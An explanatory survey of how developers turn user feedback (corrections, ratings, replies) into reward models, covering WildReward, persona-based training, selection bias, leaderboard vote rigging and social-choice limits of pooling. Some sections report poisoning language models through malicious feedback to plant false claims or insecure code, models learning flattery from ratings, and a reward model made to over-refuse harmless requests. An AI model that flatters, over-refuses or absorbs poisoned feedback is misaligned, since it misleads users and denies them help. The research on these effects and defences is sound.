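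Still, written corrections reach furthest into the substance of an answer. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers to difficult questions, mostly about maths and code. One kind of error removed the condition from a database command, so that it would delete every account instead of the inactive ones. They then asked two models to improve the answers, with different amounts of simulated feedback:

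| Feedback given | Errors fixed by the smaller model | Errors fixed by the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 86% |
| Something is wrong | 60% | 90% |
| What is wrong | 66% | 93% |
| How to fix it | 81% | 96% |

The second row is a bare complaint, much like a thumbs-down, and the last row resembles a full correction. For the smaller model, the correction helped about three times as much as the complaint. Feedback also shifted the revisions from style towards content.

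Don-Yehiya and colleagues also examined feedback from real conversations, and a language model classified only 47.9% of it as feedback that should apply to everyone who asked the same question. This is a problem for estimating a shared utility function. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has revealed their own preference, and an estimate that pooled this correction as if it were general would rate vegan pasta recipes slightly higher for everyone.

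Researchers disagree about how much training on this feedback helps. Liu and colleagues trained models on answers that a stronger model rewrote using users' complaints. This mostly helped on short questions but hurt on longer, more complex ones, compared with training on answers the stronger model wrote from scratch. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that automatic evaluation misses the benefit. In real conversations where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. That would explain some disappointing results. However, another model decided which revisions fixed the problem, and human checks agreed with it only weakly on the real conversations (a kappa of 0.24). Liu's team instead suggests that training a model to guess unspoken wishes makes it follow detailed instructions less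 closely.

### From replies to a reward model

*WildReward*, from a team at Tsinghua University, shows how a developer can build a reward model from replies alone, without any side-by-side choices. The team took English and Chinese conversations from WildChat and had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, sort users' replies into five levels:

1. Rejection, such as "This is wrong."
2. Correction, such as "You forgot to mention the limitations."
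3. Neutral or unclear, such as "Okay, next question."
4. Positive engagement, such as "Great point! What about the dynamic case?"
5. Clear satisfaction, such as "Thanks, this solves it."

The team told the labelling model to choose the neutral level unless it had strong evidence. They threw away most neutral replies, but relabelled as positive those that came within two turns of a positive reply and were similar to it in meaning. This added about 12,310 examples to the positive group, enlarging it by 29%. The team checked 20 of these cases, and 90% supported the rule.

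The instructions also allow a less conservative approach when a user's reply is unclear. The labelling model may judge the assistant's answer instead, marking it positive if it is good and negative if it is poor. Such a label records the labelling model's opinion, not the user's. The paper does not report how many labels were made this way. Its figures imply roughly 55,000 positive examples in a final set of 186,000, but criticism was 17 times as common as praise in the team's initial sample, so most of the positive labels probably rest on inference rather than on users saying they were pleased.

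The team made one more correction, for users who complained when a model had rightly refused a request. This changed only 572 labels, or 0.3% of the data, but without it the reward model was too permissive, preferring a correct refusal in just 28.5% of test cases, compared with 90.4% with it. The correction also made the model somewhat too cautious. On harmless requests, the share of cases where it preferred a helpful answer to a refusal fell from 97% to 72%, a drop that gets little discussion in the paper.

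With the neutral level gone, the remaining four become scores from 1 (rejection) to 4 (clear satisfaction). The team trained the reward model by ordinal regression, a method for predicting ordered categories. Given a conversation and an answer, together called x, the model estimates three probabilities: that the user's score y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Training minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbb{I}(y>k)\log P(y>k\mid x) + \big(1-\mathbb{I}(y>k)\big)\log\big(1-P(y>k\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

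The indicator 𝕀(y > k) is 1 if the score is above k and 0 otherwise, so the loss is small when the model assigns high probability to passing the thresholds the user's score passed and low probability to passing the others. Suppose the user gives a reply a 3, and the model's probabilities that the score is above 1, 2 and 3 are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The loss is −(ln 0.9 + ln 0.4 + ln 0.9), or about 1.13, and most of it comes from the 0.4. Raising that probability to 0.8 cuts the loss to about 0.43.

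To score a new answer, the model adds 1 to the sum of the three probabilities. In the example, this gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 2.4. A Bradley–Terry model learns only the differences between answers' scores, whereas this model puts all questions and users on one scale. That is convenient, but it assumes that the same words show the same satisfaction in every user, so "Perfect answer" counts as 4 even if one user always thanks machines and another never does.

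The larger of the team's two models, with 8 billion parameters, did about as well overall as conventional reward models, but unevenly. It scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore superficial features such as style and length, while the best conventional model scored 62.8%. It trailed the best conventional model on RewardBench, a more general test (86.0% against 95.1%), and slightly at predicting human choices (62.5% against 64.6%). It seems to have learned more from the replies about correctness than about what people would pick, which fits the evidence that written feedback concerns substance. When the team used the reward model's scores to train a version of Meta's Llama, Llama's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 using a conventional reward model.

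Adding users also helped. The team built pairs of equal-sized datasets, one with ten times as many users as the other, and the one with more users consistently produced the better reward model. This supports pooling users' data. Each benchmark question has a right answer, though, so the result shows that users' mistakes and habits cancel out better in a larger group, but not that the model represents people who want different things.

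### Rewrites and personal histories

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, use follow-ups differently. Their approach, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction, has two versions. In both, a language model first reads a user's past messages and writes a "persona", a summary in up to five points of how that person likes the assistant to respond.

In the first version, user-guided rewrites, a model finds follow-ups in which the user tried again with feedback, and revises the earlier answer accordingly. The rewrite becomes the preferred answer and the original the rejected one. The assistant then learns from these pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model for the training step. For a conversation x, persona p, preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, training maximises the average of:

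$$\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x,p)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x,p)}\right]\right)$$

Here π_θ is the assistant during training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before training, σ is the logistic function and β controls how sharply the assistant responds to preferences. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with each answer's utility replaced by how much more likely training has made that answer.

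The second version, user-based rewards, works even when the user gave no feedback on the answer. The assistant writes 64 answers to a request, and an existing reward model scores them using the persona as context. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the training pair. The user's signals affect the scores only through the persona, so this method mostly applies the reward model's existing standard of quality, adjusted for the individual.

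To test both, the researchers had an AI judge imitate each user and compare the new answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The starting model, a small version of Llama, won 32.5% of these comparisons. Rewrites raised this to 52.0%, or 54.9% when the assistant also saw the persona while answering. User-based rewards raised it to 51.3%, or 52.5% with the persona. The same kind of training without any user feedback reached 46.3% with answers rewritten from scratch and 47.9% with a reward model that ignored personas, so most of the improvement came from further training in general. The users' signals added around 3 to 8 points. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test that isn't tailored to individual users, user-based rewards scored 77.9%, barely more than the 77.0% without personas.

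Ten human participants also preferred each method's answers to the starting model's more than 70% of the time. In a separate experiment, average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the users were simulated and pointed out errors that human annotators had already found.

In ablations, where the researchers removed one part of the method at a time, rewrites improved the user-based results by 23.4 points with filtering but only 2.5 without it. The filter discards any rewrite that the reward model scores below the original, along with other pairs that look low in quality. This removes bad advice, but if Don-Yehiya and colleagues are right about AI judges, it may also remove valid corrections that the reward model wrongly scores low. As in the Tsinghua study, having more users helped, with data from 1,268 people producing better results than the same amount of data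 from 10.

The training data also has a mismatch between users' complaints and the assistant's answers. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, the researchers kept the users' messages but had Llama write new answers. A user may therefore be complaining about a fault in ChatGPT's answer that Llama's answer doesn't have. The gains suggest the method tolerates this, but a company using its own logs would have cleaner evidence.

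### One conversation, several labels

Suppose the tenant asks whether her landlord can keep her deposit for cleaning, and the assistant wrongly tells her that he can't. She replies, "But the lease mentions cleaning costs." The assistant then quotes the clause and explains that he may deduct reasonable costs. She asks, "How does that work if I cleaned the flat myself?" The assistant suggests sending the landlord dated photographs, and she writes, "Great, thanks."

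Her first reply is easy to label because it points out something the answer missed. The Tsinghua method would give that wrong answer a 2, but the simplest BlenderBot signal would count it as a success because she wrote back. Her last reply would earn the answer before it a 4 under the Tsinghua method, but it is too short to pass the BlenderBot test for joy, which requires at least five words.

The two main methods treat her question about cleaning the flat herself differently. Under the Tsinghua instructions, it is probably neutral, because she shows no attitude to the answer. But the answer was good and she gave thanks soon afterwards, so either rescue rule could change the label to positive. Under Jin and colleagues' scheme, the question could count as a second attempt with implicit feedback, because it adds a detail that the answer left out. The answer about the clause would then become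 the rejected response in a training pair, and the preferred response would be a rewrite that covers tenants who clean for themselves.

Both readings are reasonable. She may have been satisfied and moved on to the next point, or she may have wanted an answer that fitted her situation from the start. Her words don't show which, so the label depends on the labelling rules. An assistant trained on the first reading would learn to keep giving answers like that one, while an assistant trained on the second would learn to anticipate more cases and probably to write more.

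Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid labels altogether. They show the model the user's next message and measure how this changes the probability of each word, or part of a word, in the answer it has already given:

$$A_i = \log\frac{P_i^{\text{after}}}{P_i^{\text{before}}}$$

Here P_i^before is the probability the model gives to the i-th piece of the answer given only the conversation and the earlier pieces, and P_i^after is the probability given the user's next message as well. If the tenant's remark about the lease makes "he can't" less likely, training lowers the probability of those words. A request for a pasta recipe instead would barely change the probabilities, so the model would learn almost nothing. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 14,000 conversations selected for feedback raised its AlpacaEval score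 from 49.3% to 51.9%. With randomly chosen conversations, the score rose to 50.7%, but results on hard maths and coding questions fell from 14.0% to 13.4%.

The model still has to interpret the reply, but no one has to write down the categories. This makes the method simple to run but hard to audit, because it produces no scores for a developer to inspect or combine across users. Kleine Buening and colleagues also acknowledge that the method alone cannot distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

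### Criteria for choosing a signal

A developer choosing among these signals should first ask how an assistant could improve each one without giving better answers. An assistant can get more replies by being provocative or leaving things out, and more hearts by being charming. Avoiding corrections without being correct is harder, but an assistant could do it by sounding so confident that users stop checking.

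The signal also needs to come from someone who can tell whether the answer is right. A programmer who runs the code and reports an error has tested the answer, but the tenant who writes "Great, thanks" has judged only whether it sounds right, and might have written the same after the false assurance. The developer could therefore give corrections more weight where users can check the result, and wait for later evidence where they can't.

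To learn a shared estimate, the developer must separate feedback that applies to everyone from feedback about one person's wishes. The vegan correction belongs in that user's settings, while a report that the recipe leaves out the cooking time belongs in the pooled data. When a user's reply is ambiguous, asking is often better than guessing. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues built a chatbot that estimated how satisfied the user was and asked for feedback when it seemed to have made a mistake.

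Finally, the developer should record whether each label came from a user's own words or from a model's interpretation, and check a sample of the interpreted labels with the users themselves. For the tenant's assistant, the developer would rely mainly on her written corrections, use occasional side-by-side choices as a check, and give the assistant no credit for keeping her typing.

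## Correcting for noise, unrepresentative users and manipulation

Random mistakes such as misclicks cancel out across millions of users, but errors that many users share do not. Most of the available corrections have drawbacks, and some discard the views of sincere but unusual users.

### Random error and shared bias

Suppose two answers about the tenant's deposit are equally good, except that one opens by complimenting her on a clever question. Votes should split evenly, but the compliment raises that answer's long-run share by 4 percentage points, to 54%. The standard error, the typical distance between a measured percentage and its long-run value, is about 50 points divided by the square root of the number of votes.

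| Votes | Standard error | 95% range around 54% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 44% to 64% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 53% to 55% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | 53.9% to 54.1% |

With 100 votes, the result is compatible with a tie, which is correct. With a million votes, the lead is 80 times the standard error, and the Bradley–Terry model fits a utility gap of 0.16 that comes entirely from the compliment.

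Random error also introduces some bias that more data cannot remove. If each vote has a one-in-five chance of being recorded as its opposite, an answer that 73% of people prefer gets only 64% of the recorded votes, and the fitted utility gap between it and the alternative shrinks from 1 to 0.57. The preferred answer still gets the higher utility, so this matters little if the error rate is the same everywhere. But if votes on legal questions contain more errors than votes on recipes, the model will underestimate how much the quality of legal answers matters to people.

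Feedback taken from users' replies contains a lot of error. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label whole conversations, only 61% of the messages it marked as feedback matched the human labels. They also trained two small models to favour answers that users had praised and avoid answers that had drawn complaints. On WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users, one model's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 or 24.3, depending on the source of the conversations. The other model's score barely changed with one source and rose considerably with the other. When both models instead learned from a stronger model's answers, training on requests that had drawn complaints gave no better WildBench scores than training on requests chosen at random.

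*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving chatbots in production, describes several biases that many users share. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model trained on those ratings learned to favour flattery. They also tended to reward the final answer and leave useful clarifying questions unrated, so the model learned to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. The share of positive ratings varied so much between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a reward model could predict ratings well from the activity alone. The team therefore used predicted ratings only as extra scores for ranking candidate answers, and did not train the chatbot directly to maximise them.

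A developer who knows what the bias is can add it to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = u(A) - u(B) + \gamma\,\big(f(A) - f(B)\big)$$

Here f measures how flattering an answer is, and γ is the effect of flattery on votes. The developer estimates γ from pairs that differ mainly in flattery, then leaves that term out when scoring answers. Chatbot Arena makes similar adjustments for length and style, according to *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025). The adjustment also removes anything people sincerely value in the feature. Some of the 4 points may come from users who like a warm tone, and the developer can't tell from the votes how many. The adjustment also doesn't correct for biases that nobody has measured.

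### Who reacts and who stays silent

Most users never rate an answer, so the ones who do can mislead a developer even if every rating is honest. Suppose 1,000 people receive an answer and half are satisfied. If 6% of the satisfied users react and 2% of the dissatisfied ones do, the developer records 30 positive reactions and 10 negative ones. The record is 75% positive, although only 50% of users were satisfied. In general:

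$$\frac{\text{positive reactions}}{\text{negative reactions}} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{r_+}{r_-}$$

where s is the share of users who are satisfied, and r₊ and r₋ are the chances that a satisfied and a dissatisfied user will react. In the example, the true odds are 1 to 1 and satisfied users are three times as likely to react, so the recorded odds are 3 to 1.

Feedback can also understate quality, because people complain when something breaks. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed assistant whose feedback suggested a quality of 34%, compared with 83% after correction. By the formula above, this would require dissatisfied users to react nine or ten times as often as satisfied ones.

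The standard correction is to reweight the reactions to match a known population. Suppose programming questions make up 20% of conversations but 60% of ratings, and 40% of those ratings are positive. Other questions make up the remaining 80% of conversations and 40% of ratings, and 80% of their ratings are positive. The raw average is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 80%, or 56%. Weighting each group by its share of conversations gives 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 80%, or 72%. A developer can do the same with countries, languages or age groups if it knows how many users belong to each.

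Reweighting ratings by topic or country works only if, within each group, the people who rate answers are as satisfied as the people who don't. If satisfaction affects whether people rate answers, the bias remains after reweighting.

Morandi and Viswanathan at Cisco tested how much it matters that some users are more likely to react to an answer than others. They took 20,000 answers that GPT-4 had already scored, counted the 62% with high scores as satisfactory, and hid the scores. They then simulated users whose chance of reacting varied by topic, with dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to react as satisfied ones.

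| Method | Estimated share satisfactory | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Raw average of reactions | 26% | – |
| Reweighted by topic | 36% | 33% to 40% |
| Reweighted by topic, with assumed reaction rates | 55% | 38% to 72% |

After reweighting by topic, the estimate was still off by 26 points, and its range was too narrow to reflect that error. In 50 repetitions with different simulated reactions, the range never included the true value.

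The developer has too few numbers to work out what share of users were satisfied. For each topic, it knows how many people gave a thumbs-up and how many gave a thumbs-down, but it doesn't know the share satisfied or how often satisfied and dissatisfied users react. Suppose 1,000 conversations yield 30 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down. Perhaps 750 users were satisfied and 4% of them gave a thumbs-up, while 24% of the other 250 gave a thumbs-down. Or perhaps 300 were satisfied and 10% of them gave a thumbs-up, while about 9% of the other 700 gave a thumbs-down. Both explanations fit the counts equally well, and a million conversations with the same proportions wouldn't show which is right.

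The third method avoids this by assuming that about 7% of satisfied users react and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to, with some room for error. The range it produced included the true value in all 50 repetitions but was typically about 40 points wide. When satisfaction had no effect on who reacted, the method's assumptions were wrong and it missed by 12.5 points, while a simple reweighting was almost exact.

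Morandi and Viswanathan seem too optimistic in saying that operators can read the two assumed rates off any feedback channel. Operators can see the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up, but that ratio depends on the quality of the answers as well as on who reacts. Satisfied users in the simulation also had an average reaction rate of 7%, exactly the rate assumed in the method, and a real operator could not count on guessing so accurately. A sounder approach would be to ask a random sample of users for a rating and follow up until most of them reply. That costs money and interrupts people, and those who never reply may still differ from those who do.

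The method also discards conversations that do not fit a large enough topic cluster, which were 49% of the total in the test. The corrected estimate therefore covers only common requests.

Signals such as copying an answer have a similar problem, because there is no opposite action to show dislike. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* assumes that users copy an answer only if they like it and are inclined to act on it. Suppose 60% of users like an answer. If 90% of those who like it copy it, a user who doesn't copy it has only a 13% chance of having liked it. If just 20% copy it, as might happen in casual conversation, that chance is 55%. For each answer, the method estimates how likely users are to like it and how likely those who like it are to copy it, then counts not copying as partly positive and partly negative.

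In tests on three datasets, this method explained 31%, 52% and 79% of the variation in true preferences, compared with 12%, 15% and 55% when the researchers treated all silence as dislike. But the reactions were simulated, and the proof that the method is unbiased assumes correct estimates of how likely users are to like an answer and, if they do, to act on it. The copy rate alone can't separate the two, since a rate of 12% could mean that 60% of users like the answer and 20% of those copy it, or that 20% like it and 60% of those copy it. The method also assumes that everyone who copies an answer likes it, but a tenant might copy a bad answer to show a friend how bad it is.

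### Impulse and considered judgement

Even honest reactions from every user could mislead a developer, because people often do things they would rather not do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest wants more, while the guest hopes the host will take the bowl away.

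Their mathematical model describes someone scrolling through posts or videos. One part of the person, system 1, is impulsive, and the other, system 2, thinks ahead. After each item, there is a probability p that system 1 wants another, in which case the person carries on automatically. Otherwise system 2 decides. System 2 gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the person could have been doing. If the person visits at all, the expected number of items T and the expected net benefit S to system 2 are:

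$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the time when system 2 is still enjoying itself. The second covers the time after it has had enough, while impulse keeps the person scrolling. With v = 2 and W = 1, three versions of a product compare as follows:

| Version | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
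| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More worthwhile | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More compulsive | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |

The last two versions raise usage by the same amount, but one nearly doubles the benefit and the other removes most of it. A company that sees only session length cannot tell them apart. If it makes the compulsive version more compulsive, usage will keep rising until p passes 5/6. At that point a visit does the person more harm than good, and system 2 decides to stop visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going cold turkey. They do not treat every appeal to impulse as bad, since some items please both systems.

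The model is about feeds, but it applies fairly directly to an assistant that ends every answer with a tempting offer to continue. Ratings may have the same problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) searched conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, that users had rated thumbs up or down for ones that might weaken users' ability to judge or act for themselves. Users appear to have rated these conversations favourably, at least in the short term. This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would give, because the ratings covered whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

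The developer can look for behaviour that system 2 controls. In the model, system 2 decides whether to visit, so return visits are better evidence of benefit than long sessions. But they give little warning, because people keep returning as long as they get any net benefit. The developer can also ask people later. For example, the tenant can say whether the assistant's advice helped once the dispute over the deposit is settled. Few people will answer months afterwards, so this gives better evidence from a smaller and less representative group. The developer also has to decide that the later judgement should count for more. Kleinberg and colleagues assume this, which is reasonable for potato chips but less obviously so for someone who enjoyed a silly conversation and later feels they ought to have been working.

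### Fake and coordinated feedback

Some feedback is insincere. Trolls who vote at random act like random error and shrink the fitted gaps, while those who agree on a target act like shared bias. If 1,000 genuine users split evenly between two answers and 100 coordinated votes go to one of them, the coordinated votes make up 9% of the total and raise that answer's share to 54.5%, slightly more than the compliment did. With a million genuine votes, the same 100 would barely change the share.

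Genuine votes protect against manipulation only if they are about the same question. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who could only write requests and rate the answers. They mixed the attacker's ratings into ordinary feedback and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the result. With 200 malicious examples among 2,000, the model went from choosing a false statement about an invented animal in 5% of two-option questions to choosing it in as many as 65%. For false financial news, a model trained on 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones chose the false statement 73% of the time, compared with 34% for a model trained without malicious examples.

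Success therefore depended mainly on the number of malicious examples and much less on their share. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because ordinary feedback concerns other subjects and so doesn't counteract the false claim. The model's general abilities hardly changed, so a developer checking only standard benchmarks would probably notice nothing.

The attack was much weaker when the researchers asked open questions. The model mostly answered as it had before the attack, and even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were malicious, it repeated false claims in only 16% of answers. Insecure programming habits spread more easily, appearing in 60% of the relevant open-ended coding answers. The researchers used small open models, and commercial systems may have safeguards that they could not test. Still, the results cast doubt on the idea that a large group of users automatically outweighs a small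 one.

Public leaderboards are a second test case because they fit a Bradley–Terry model to votes from anyone who visits. Min and colleagues added simulated votes to about 1.7 million past votes from Chatbot Arena, to avoid interfering with the real site. With 20,000 added votes, a strategy that voted only when the favoured model appeared raised it by an average of about 4 places. A strategy that also voted between other models raised it by about 10, because the Bradley–Terry model fits all the scores together and those votes can affect the favoured model's score. Min and colleagues report that a few hundred votes can be enough to improve a ranking. Adding 100,000 ordinary votes reduced the effect by only about one place.

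When two models are close, a few votes can decide which ranks higher, even without an attacker. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing the most influential 0.003% of votes could change which model came first on Chatbot Arena. Standard errors don't measure this sensitivity, because they describe the effect of losing votes at random. Rankings from MT-bench were more robust, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its expert annotators and carefully written questions. Using experts has a drawback for this proposal, since it replaces users' preferences with those of a small selected group.

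Min and colleagues tried several defences. Suspending accounts that cast long runs of identical votes removed 80% of the gain from one crude strategy, but more varied voting can get past this rule. Comparing each account's votes with the normal pattern caught some further strategies but missed others. It also casts suspicion on honest users with unusual tastes.

They also tried discarding votes that contradict past results. If the existing scores give one model more than a 70% chance of beating another, this filter discards any vote for the underdog. It gave only partial protection, as the broader strategies still gained 6 or 7 places. The same rule could do serious harm if a developer applied it to preferences. In the tenant's case, 73% of users choose answer A, so the filter would discard every vote for answer B, even though the other 27% sincerely want it. It would also keep any coordinated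 votes for A. A filter like this also makes old results hard to update, because it can't distinguish people who have changed their minds from attackers.

A developer can limit how much each account contributes without judging the content of its votes. This makes flooding harder, but it also reduces the influence of sincere people who give a lot of useful feedback. An attacker can respond by opening more accounts, which are harder to detect if the developer has promised not to collect conversations.

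### Exaggeration and the cost of preventing it

Users can distort an estimate by misreporting their preferences, even without fake accounts. Suppose Ana cares only about brevity and Ben only about caution. One answer scores 0.5 on both, and another scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on caution. If both users report honestly, the first answer has a total utility of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the second has 0.75, so the assistant gives the first. Now suppose Ana also pretends to dislike caution as much as Ben likes it. Their reports on caution cancel out, leaving only brevity to count. The assistant switches to the second answer, which raises Ana's utility from 0.5 to 0.75 and reduces Ben's from 0.5 to 0.

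This example is adapted from *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025). A method is strategyproof if nobody can expect to gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever everyone else reports. The paper proves that two existing methods for learning from diverse people are not strategyproof, and that under one of them, a single person misreporting for their own gain can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case.

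Complete protection against manipulation can also greatly reduce average utility. With k people, any fully strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average utility, so with 100 people it might achieve only 1%. The proof builds on a classic result about voting, which implies that such a method must either always follow one particular person or always choose between the same two options. That person may disagree with everyone else, and the two options may be ones that nobody likes. Real disagreements will rarely be this extreme, but collecting more data doesn't remove the limit.

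Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for approximate protection, using the median. Suppose five people give caution weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean and the median are both 0.5. If the last person reports 10 instead of 0.8, the mean jumps to 2.34, but the median stays at 0.5. Their method estimates each person's weights separately, takes the median for each feature, and trains the assistant to do well even if the estimates are somewhat wrong. With d features, k people and n comparisons from each person, the gain from misreporting shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), and the loss in average utility is at most on the order of:

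$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The first term falls as more people take part, but the second rises. To keep the second term constant when the number of people doubles, each person has to make four times as many comparisons. That is manageable for a panel of paid labellers but not for millions of users who each leave a rating or two. The guarantee also assumes that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of known features and that the assistant can adjust each feature independently. Often it can't. For example, adding a warning to an answer also makes the answer longer.

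Even when everyone is honest, the median can also leave out a strong need that few users share. Suppose four people give no weight to formatting that works with a screen reader, and a fifth, who is blind, gives it a weight of 5. The mean is 1 but the median is 0, so the method ignores the feature. Her report is treated the same way as an exaggerated one, because the number alone doesn't show whether she is exaggerating.

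## What one pooled utility function does when people disagree

A pooled estimate can rank two answers in the wrong order even if every user takes part and nobody cheats. Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A to answer B by 2 units of utility, and the other 40% prefer B by 5. If a unit means the same for everyone, B has the higher average utility, because A's average advantage over B is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.8.

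Now let each user choose once, following the Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities. Users in the larger group choose A 88.1% of the time, and users in the smaller group choose it 0.7% of the time. A's share of all choices is therefore:

$$0.6 \times 88.1\% + 0.4 \times 0.7\% = 53.1\%$$

If a developer fits a single Bradley–Terry model to these choices, A gets a lead of ln(53.1/46.9), or 0.12. This order is wrong, and more data make it more certain, with A ahead in about 70% of samples of 100 choices, 97% of samples of 1,000 and practically every sample of 10,000. The lead is small, but training can turn even a small gap in scores into a large change in what an assistant says, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

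The error comes from the shape of the logistic curve, which flattens as preferences get stronger:

| Strength of preference | Chance of choosing the preferred answer | Points above an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 38.1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 49.3 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 50.0 |

A preference of 5 is two and a half times as strong as a preference of 2, but it moves a user's choices only 1.3 times as far from 50%. The larger group raises A's share by 0.6 × 38.1, or 22.8 points, and the smaller group lowers it by 0.4 × 49.3, or 19.7 points. The smaller group can never lower it by more than 20 points, even if its members choose B every time, so A would still win however strongly they preferred B.

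*The Sign Estimator* describes the same effect as a hidden weighting. If the differences between the compared answers follow a normal distribution, the pooled model recovers a weighted average of people's utilities, in which each person's weight is the typical variance of their choices. Someone who chooses A 88% of the time has a variance of 0.105, and someone who chooses B 99.3% of the time has a variance of 0.007, so the model gives more weight to people who waver. The paper overstates the effect when it adds that people with extremely strong preferences drop out. Under its own assumptions, their weight shrinks in proportion as their preferences grow, so their total influence levels off, as in the 60/40 example.

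### Pooling as a Borda count

With more than two answers, the pooled model behaves like a voting rule from the eighteenth century. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that it ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats another answer drawn from the same pool:

$$\text{Borda}(x) = \sum_{y} \mu(y)\, P(x \succ y)$$

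Here μ(y) is answer y's share of the pool, and P(x ≻ y) is the share of comparisons between x and y in which users choose x.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the fitted scores rank answers in the same order as their recorded win rates. Fitting the model means adjusting each answer's score until its predicted win rate against the pool equals its recorded win rate. Every answer faces the same pool, so an answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate, and therefore a higher recorded one. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each answer any score.

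A win rate measures how many alternatives an answer beats, not by how much. If people always choose what they prefer, the Borda count in effect replaces each person's utility for an answer with its percentile among the available answers, then averages the percentiles. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The pooled model learns to leave it out, which saves the majority a little time but deprives poorer students of information they need to pay for college.

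The same rule can favour an answer that few people love. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally common types of user and summaries of three lengths:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who want detail | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Users who want brevity | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Users who mildly prefer the middle | 0 | 1 | 0 |
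| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average utility, but the Borda count ranks them first because they win 50.3% of their comparisons with each alternative. Halpern and colleagues describe this tendency more neutrally, as favouring options that many people find acceptable over options that fewer people strongly support. That may be a reasonable policy for an assistant's default behaviour, where giving many people something tolerable could matter more than delighting a few. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But a developer who wants a compromise should choose one deliberately, because the Borda count doesn't guarantee one and in the 60/40 example it follows the larger group.

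The ranking also depends on which answers the developer happened to compare. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, half of users value three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. The averages are 4.5, 5 and 4, so the second answer is best. The pooled model also ranks it first if the third answer makes up 2% of the pool and the other two share the rest equally. If the third answer's share rises to 4%, the model ranks the first answer highest, because users prefer the first answer to the third 57% of the time and the second to the third only 52% of the time. The ranking changes even though users' preferences haven't, and the problem remains with unlimited data.

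Halpern and colleagues note that adding near-duplicate answers to the pool can change the scores of unrelated answers. This matters for language models because they produce many paraphrases of the same answer. The developer can reduce the effect by changing how much each comparison counts. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites work by Procaccia and colleagues showing that a suitable reweighting makes the Bradley–Terry model robust to such copies.

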